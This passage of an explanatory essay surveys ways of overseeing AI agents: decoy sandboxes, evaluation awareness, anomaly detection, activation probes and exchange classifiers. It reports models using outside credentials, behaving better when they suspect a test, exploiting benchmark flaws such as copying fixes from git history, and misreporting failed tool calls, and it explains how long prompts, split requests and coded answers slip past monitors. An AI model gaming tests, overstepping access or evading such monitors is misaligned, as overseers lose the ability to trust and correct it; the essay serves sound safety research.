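Anthropic has used a decoy of this kind on its own models, a sandbox that it deliberately weakened. The test counts how often a model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the results:

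| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate drops sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but the two newer models are too close to rank. A rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, which would matter for an agent that meets many opportunities to overstep. The rate doesn't estimate how often the model oversteps in ordinary work, where most tasks offer no such opportunity, and it doesn't distinguish overreach from anything worse.

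The drop could mean that the newer model stays within limits more reliably, or that it more often recognises a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### When the model suspects a test

Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that an AI with bad aims has as much reason as a good one to behave well while people are deciding whether to release it, so good behaviour under test proves little. He was writing about hypothetical machines, but current models often remark that they may be in a test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

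Anthropic's own audits produced a lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal state in each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. By that scoring, it had done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two figures need not conflict, because AISI counted cases where the model raised the possibility of a test, whereas Anthropic counted cases where that possibility appeared to affect what the model did.

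Models from more than one company can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some later experimental models.

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and several experiments suggest that it does. Hobbhahn's talk describes one in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on a similar experiment, in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested led to moderate increases in misaligned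 behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler test, which came two days after Fable 5.2's release. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. peralice gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs that took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is the most direct evidence that the newer model's good scores depend partly on knowing about the test.

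By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions during real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

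These findings may be compatible, because a model that suspects a test also forms a view of the test's purpose. A model that thinks someone is checking its honesty has a reason to leave the decoy alone, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise where nothing is real may exploit every opening it finds. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, saw the second pattern in a simulation of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

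Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When a model behaves well, a developer needs to know how much its suspicion of being tested contributed, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of this effect. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% comes from recognising the test. Opus 5.5 scored about as well in the sandbox and showed somewhat less awareness of being tested in the audits, which is weak evidence that recognition does not explain the whole drop.

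### Realistic tests and decoys in live use

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each one fixed and has the new model continue from there. Because the model sees what real users wrote, it has fewer signs that it is being tested, and the sample covers problems that a test designer might not have imagined. The conversations have to be recent because, OpenAI notes, people's use of AI has changed so much in a few years that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures.

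Replaying a recorded session is harder with agents. Once the new agent issues a command that the old one did not, someone has to make up the computer's reply, and an odd reply can reveal the test. Any decoy also has to be made up, because the original session did not contain one.

Ivanov has built tests for scheming, called LURE, and reports that they were indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov also argues that constant suspicion is tolerable. If a model suspects a test 96% of the time both in tests and in real use, the suspicion does not help it behave differently in the two. AISI's 96% would be much more informative alongside how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work.

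A laboratory needs data from ordinary work to get that figure. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that every method of measuring whether a model can recognise tests, including probes and reading its chain of thought, needs checking against the model's behaviour in deployment. A laboratory can make a test look more realistic, but it can't establish from tests alone that the model treats them like real work.

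Decoys in live use supply some of this data. The company could leave its fake salary list in place after the agent starts work. The users and tasks would then be real, so only the decoy could look artificial. An agent that suspects decoys everywhere would also have a reason to leave unexplained files and credentials alone, which is what the company wants.

But live decoys can't reveal harm that involves no decoy. If the agent's job gives it access to the real salary list, it can leak that list without touching the fake one. A model may also learn to recognise decoys. On peralice's set of decoy tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming benchmark with flaws that nobody had planted, it exploited them. That is only one task, but a model that had become better at spotting bait without becoming more honest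 would be expected to behave this way. Training on decoys could produce the same pattern, so a developer who trains on them should test with a different kind of decoy.

A developer can check whether agents behave differently in tests by placing the same decoy in tests and live work, then comparing how often agents touch it on similar tasks. If agents use a fake key in 3% of test runs and 10% of comparable live runs, the tests understate the problem. When contact is rare, the comparison needs many live runs, and a person must read the cases to separate accidents from overreach.

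## Detecting departures from normal behaviour

Anomaly detection covers more behaviour than a decoy, which only catches an agent that interacts with it. The developer records what a system does when it is working properly and raises an alarm when it does something sufficiently different. The developer doesn't need examples of the harm, or even an idea of what form it might take. However, unusual behaviour is often harmless, so this method can raise false alarms.

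For the file-sending agent, the developer would go through five steps:

1. Collect trusted examples, such as several hundred past runs that someone has reviewed and found to be in order.
2. Record features of each run, which are numbers that describe it. Some can come from outside the model, such as which tools it called and in what order. Others can come from its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while processing text.
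3. Model how the features are distributed across the trusted runs. The simplest model consists of each feature's average, its spread and how the features vary together.
4. Score each new run by its distance from that distribution.
5. Set a threshold, for example at the score that 1% of trusted runs exceed. The developer should calculate this from trusted runs left out of step 3, because a run tends to look closer to an average that it helped to determine.

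### Measuring the distance

A common score for step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new case and μ is the average of the trusted examples. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives differences less weight in directions where the trusted examples vary a lot and more weight where they hardly vary.

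Suppose the developer records two features, the number of files the agent sent and the number the user asked for, and rescales each to have mean zero and variance one. The agent usually sends about as many files as the user wants, so the correlation is high, say 0.9. The formula then becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

At the point (2, 2), the agent sent unusually many files to a user who asked for unusually many. At (2, −2), it sent unusually many to a user who asked for unusually few. Both points are about 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

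| Run | D² | D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 | 8.9 |

If the features follow a normal distribution, about 12% of trusted runs will be at least as far out as the first point, and almost none will be as far out as the second. Separate limits on each feature would miss this difference. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which models only safe prompts, shows the same advantage on real text. Mahalanobis distance separated safe prompts from toxic ones far better because it accounted for the covariance of the safe data.

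Activations have thousands of dimensions rather than two. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer trusted examples than features, the matrix has no inverse. Researchers therefore often reduce the number of dimensions first or ignore the correlations. Ignoring them simplifies the calculation, but the two runs above would then get the same score.

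### Catching failures that nobody labelled

Developers can also train a classifier on labelled examples of harm, but it may miss kinds of harm that the labels do not cover. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly detection can fill this gap. They trained classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set, including scheming, extreme flattery and deception about tool calls.

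In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeded and was labelled safe. In the test conversation, a call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked. The classifier did not flag this, but an anomaly detector did because the error was unlike anything in the training data.

Feng and colleagues added two anomaly detectors to the classifier. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45% at a low false positive rate. This was a bigger gain than the researchers got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined check still missed more than half of the failures.

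### Asking whether the reason was normal

The methods above look for cases that differ from the trusted ones, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced for an unusual reason, even if the input and output both look ordinary. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of research at ARC, a group that works on AI alignment theory.

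Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. On every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond, and the picture looks normal. But the normal explanation, that the cameras are picking up light from the same stable object, no longer applies.

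Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on an input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Across the trusted examples, f varies around its mean, E[f], for reasons that count as normal. For a new input x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] those same reasons explain. If they leave a large part unexplained, the case is anomalous. An odd input may pass this test because the model handles it in the usual way, and an innocuous one may fail because the model does not.

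Christiano hoped the method would help with a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit, then gives deliberately false answers once in use. Both behaviours might involve the same parts of the network, but the reasons for the answers would differ. The proposal needs a formal definition of "explanation" and a way of finding explanations for large networks, and in 2022 ARC had neither. Most experiments therefore measure instead how far a model's internal features are from those on trusted examples, assuming that these features differ when the reasons for an answer differ.

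### The "quirky" model experiments

EleutherAI, a research group, built a test for this in 2023 by training language models to answer questions in two ways. The model answered as accurately as it could if the prompt began with "Alice", and followed a faulty rule if it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone does not always show which method the model used. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports strong results in telling the two apart without labels.

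Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, identified a shortcut in that test. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every quirky one the name Bob, so a detector fitted only on Alice prompts could succeed by responding to the unfamiliar name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve from each group. This resembles a supervisor's position, since people can check a model's easy answers more reliably than its hard ones. With Mahalanobis distance on one model's activations, the extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and often made it much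 worse. Some of the shortcut may remain, because the models had to learn which names belonged to which group.

The detectors ran in two settings. In the online setting, they had only the trusted examples and had to catch quirky behaviour the first time it appeared. In the offline setting, they also had the unlabelled test cases, so they could look for directions in which these varied more than the trusted ones. The offline setting suits a developer who reviews logs in batches and can tolerate some bad behaviour before finding it. The online setting is closer to that of a tripwire that must stop a serious harm the first time it occurs.

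Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were the average AUROCs across tasks for three of the detectors that used activations:

| Setting | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |

Quantum entropy combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the new cases show the most extra variation. The local outlier factor flags a case if it lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues also tried features more closely related to mechanisms, such as estimates of how much altering each part of the network would change the answer. These features did about as well as activations on Mistral, with an AUROC of up to 0.852, but no better on Llama. A method that rephrased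 the question and measured how much the answer changed did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.506.

Llama's averages understate the detectors somewhat. They include three tasks (NLI, SciQ and hemisphere) on which Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions, so there was little quirky behaviour to find. Without those tasks, its offline average rises from 0.791 to about 0.90. But the results for individual tasks still vary widely. For the online detectors, they were:

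| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
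| Logical inference between sentences (NLI) | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama learned the quirky behaviour on city populations, but its best online detector was only slightly better than chance. The "best" columns are also optimistic, because a developer building a tripwire for an unknown kind of misbehaviour would not know in advance which detector to choose.

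A change in conditions can mislead a detector, as happened with the science questions. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even normal behaviour on the hard questions looked unfamiliar. Llama's mean AUROC was 0.415, below 0.5, so normal cases tended to score as more anomalous than quirky ones.

One result supports the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. When Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer, checking the output cannot distinguish them, but the offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions for Mistral, compared with 0.964 where the answers differed. It was therefore detecting something about the model's internal processing, though this may have been the type of character in the prompt rather than the faulty reasoning.

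Running several of these detectors together would probably add little. The results of the Mahalanobis and local outlier detectors correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network, so the two tended to fail in the same places. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

A newer method addresses Christiano's original question more directly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes making many small random changes to a model's weights and recording how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on the new case and on the trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same internal mechanisms for both. The score is usually the average correlation between the loss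 on the new case and the losses on the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour chosen by an attacker. It achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor, including some in models whose makers had disguised the activations to defeat other detectors. However, a planted backdoor is an unusually clear-cut case of a separate mechanism. The method also has to run each new input through many altered copies of the model, so checking every action would take a lot of compute.

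### Anomalies in agents' action logs

An agent's log provides other features, such as the tools the agent called, the results and the time each step took. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such logs and warns that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. Among other things, the review checks whether a log records the agent's permissions. Without that information, a detector may not be able to tell authorised use of an administrator key from overreach.

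Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied the five steps to agents that handle simulated airline and retail customers. Their trusted examples were successful runs, and their main feature was the model's activations just before each action. They scored each step by

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where h is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in trusted runs. This is the simplified distance that ignores correlations. A run's score was that of its most unusual step, and the threshold allowed the detector to flag 10% of good runs.

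The detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.551 for one that used the text of the run. But counting the steps alone gave 0.716, because failing agents often worked for longer. Anyone testing an anomaly detector should therefore compare it with a simple step count before concluding that it detects more than run length.

At the chosen threshold, precision was 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first. The test also provides little evidence about dangerous actions, because in most failures the agent gave up. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained a step that made the task impossible to complete.

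The trusted examples also go out of date. Naagarajan and Streif found that their reference did not carry over cleanly to a new domain or remain valid when the agent changed. A company that replaces the model behind its file-sending agent would have to collect new trusted runs, and would not have a reliable detector until it had enough of them.

Detectors do considerably better when they learn from labelled errors. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) tested 25 anomaly detection methods on the logs of agents working together on escape-room puzzles. The best AUROC was 0.60 for methods with no training examples, 0.70 for those that learned only from normal actions, and 0.88 for those that learned from labelled errors. Methods without labelled errors were often worse at detecting errors in puzzles the agents failed than in puzzles they still solved. A mistake that led to failure could look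 plausible when it was made.

Speed is one advantage of small detectors. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes one that checks an agent's plan in 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 for a language model acting as judge. That is fast enough to check plans before the agent acts. Its F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94, but this was measured on synthetic data. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that halts an agent after an anomalous step, before it takes the next one. This detector was trained on good runs that had been deliberately corrupted, so it loses some of the independence from known kinds of failure that makes anomaly detection attractive.

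### Unusual and dangerous are different things

A user might write to the file-sending agent in Swahili for the first time to ask for a public brochure. The request is harmless, but its features may be far from those of any trusted run. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar harmless cases may flag a much larger share of unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues included harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark to measure this kind of false alarm.

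Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much false positives can increase in unfamiliar cases. Their detectors had this problem even though they learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions. One flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, so that none was familiar, its overall false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A company that gives its agent a set of new tools should expect a similar problem.

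Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they no longer count as unusual. Someone has to review each case first, or the detector could learn to treat harmful behaviour as normal.

Missed exploits are harder to fix than false alarms. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults, some agents used "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, to find the official repair and copy it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. A detector that looks for rare commands would probably miss the action too, because programmers often run "git log".

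Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, such as the runs of one model compared with those of its rivals. A language model summarises each action without the details of the particular project, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. For group g and a point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

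and highlights the areas where the difference is large. A person then reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether they are a problem.

On Commit0, a coding test, Hodoscope revealed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was copying original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three sets of runs, a reviewer following Hodoscope's ranking would reach a confirmed case of misbehaviour within about four actions on average. On the SWE-bench runs, the reviewer would need to check three actions with Hodoscope, 29 with random sampling and 87 with an outlier detector that Zhong and colleagues adapted for comparison.

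Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and it loses its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. It can also miss misbehaviour that is too rare to form a visible cluster. If the file-sending agent leaked the salary list only once, in an email that otherwise looked like its usual work, the leak would probably not stand out on the map.

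## Detecting known kinds of misuse with probes and classifiers

To detect a familiar kind of misuse, such as asking a model for help with a cyberattack, a developer can collect examples, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a detector to tell them apart. Google DeepMind uses such detectors in Gemini, and Anthropic has run them on real conversations with Claude. Anomaly detection is better suited to harms that nobody has described yet.

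### Reading the text or the activations

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares two common designs. The first uses a separate language model to classify the conversation. This can be a general model prompted with a description of the misuse, or a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The second uses a probe, which reads activations that the monitored model has already computed.

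A text classifier can check any model, because it only needs the conversation. But it has to process the whole conversation itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says this can double the cost of the service if the classifier is about as capable as the model it checks. A probe avoids most of that cost, but it needs access to the model's internals and works only on the model whose activations it learned from.

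The simplest design is the linear probe. At a chosen layer of the network, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token, then averages the scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ (w · xⱼ) + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

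The probe takes very little compute to run, because it adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer of this model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

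Probes save computation but lose some accuracy. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. That is good performance for almost no computation, but a classifier that small is not strong.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a request for help with an attack takes up 50 consecutive tokens, each of which scores 5, while every harmless token scores −1. The threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the alarm sounds. If the user pastes the same request into 99,950 tokens of ordinary code, the average is

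(50 × 5 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1

and no alarm sounds. With these scores, the request goes unnoticed in any prompt of 300 tokens or more.

One remedy is to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes two versions of this. A softmax probe derives the weights from the token scores themselves, and an attention probe learns a separate calculation for them. Another remedy is to average over short windows and keep only the highest result. For the invented request, the three methods give these scores:

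| Length of prompt | Plain average | Softmax-weighted average | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.00 | 4.99 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.88 | 5 |

Softmax weighting raises the number of harmless tokens needed to outweigh a harmful one, but a long enough input can still contain that many. Each harmful token here counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one, so a million harmless tokens still outweigh it.

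The maximum doesn't fade with length, but false alarms become more likely, because a long harmless prompt contains many windows and any one of them can set off the alarm. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the windows were independent, a million of them would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. A probe that uses the maximum therefore has to score harmless windows below the threshold very reliably.

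### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and both groups' questions resemble everyday programming questions.

Their training set had 3,175 examples, mostly short attack prompts and short harmless ones, with only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They set the thresholds on short prompts alone. The test added much longer prompts, attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to hide their purpose. A rating model compared the responses to the rewritten prompts with the response of a Gemini model without safety training, to confirm that the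 rewriting had not made the request harmless.

The long prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks by placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. They also removed 1,711 long attack prompts whose harmful request had appeared in the training data, because the probe could have scored well on them just by recognising the request.

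The probe they selected for further experiments, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, combines learned weights with short windows:

1. A small two-layer neural network transforms the activations for each token.
2. From the result, the probe calculates a value v, which indicates how harmful the token looks, and a weight α, which determines how much it counts.
3. For each run of ten consecutive tokens, the probe takes the weighted average, Σαv / Σα.
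4. The highest of these averages is the score.

The probe does this with ten sets of learned weights. The table compares it with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify text. The moving-average probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, and its score is the highest value that average reaches.

| Test prompts | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
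|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
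| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming prompts | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. An ordinary attention probe, which weights tokens across the whole prompt rather than within windows, missed 87.88% of them. Although the selected probe was trained without long prompts, it missed only 3.03%, half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

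The moving-average probe caught more of the multi-turn and red-teaming attacks than any other detector in the table. But it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so at this threshold it often reacted to the subject of a conversation rather than to harm.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked. That probe missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. Changing the probe's design achieved nearly the same result with far fewer resources. The design also affected the error more than the random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Across designs, this reduced the error by a median of 0.003, whereas the gap between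 the typical linear probe and the typical probe of the best design was 0.039.

The rewritten attacks from automated red-teaming were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe trained mainly on plainly worded attacks has had few disguised examples to learn from, whereas a language model can work out the intent behind a request. This is one reason to pass uncertain cases from the probe to a language model, an arrangement that Kramár and colleagues also tested. Another reason is that the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, so a service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse seven harmless requests in every thousand.

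Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible. Many of their results have wide error bars, so the ranking of the better probes is uncertain. They studied only prompts, so their work doesn't measure how well a probe would detect a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt.

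### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic encountered that problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules called the constitution. An earlier version used one text classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the model's answer without the prompt.

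Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past this arrangement. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and had the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answered in coded language, such as innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this general type. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

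Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then evaluates the answer in batches as the model writes it. In tests, paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

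The exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers than the older system had, so the checks took 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers used a linear probe on the protected model itself. The probe reads activations from every layer, and its score can stop an answer partway through. Scoring unfinished answers makes the probe harder to train, because each label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text. If the training treated every token in a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to give high scores to ordinary openings.

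Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's training error according to its current score. Suppose three positions in an exchange score −3, −3 and 2. Their weights are proportional to e⁻³, e⁻³ and e², so the last position gets about 98.7% of the total. If the exchange is harmful, training mostly raises that last score and has little effect on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, training mostly lowers the last score, which might have caused a false alarm. The researchers also average scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

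The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, nearly matching the rate for a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. But the probe's and classifier's mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either score alone.

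The final system combines them. The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a text classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then decides the case. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the earlier versions:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
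| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but the older system in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe therefore greatly reduced the computation needed but did not reduce refusals.

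The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. The final system's rate of 0.00505 per thousand attempts comes from a single weakness, found in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final system were no better than the older one, a count that low would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. This is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, but the questions and the payments to attackers changed between tests.

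Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one method that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The paid attackers also hadn't found a method that got similarly detailed answers to every question from the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

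### Finding the harmful part of a long session

A refusal system only has to decide whether to stop, but someone supervising an agent may also need to know which request or action was harmful, so that the harmless work can continue. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for this at Reflection AI, which develops the Beam models. They used a language model to divide each session into passages, such as a request or an action, and label each one separately. They then trained the probe on more than a million of these passages.

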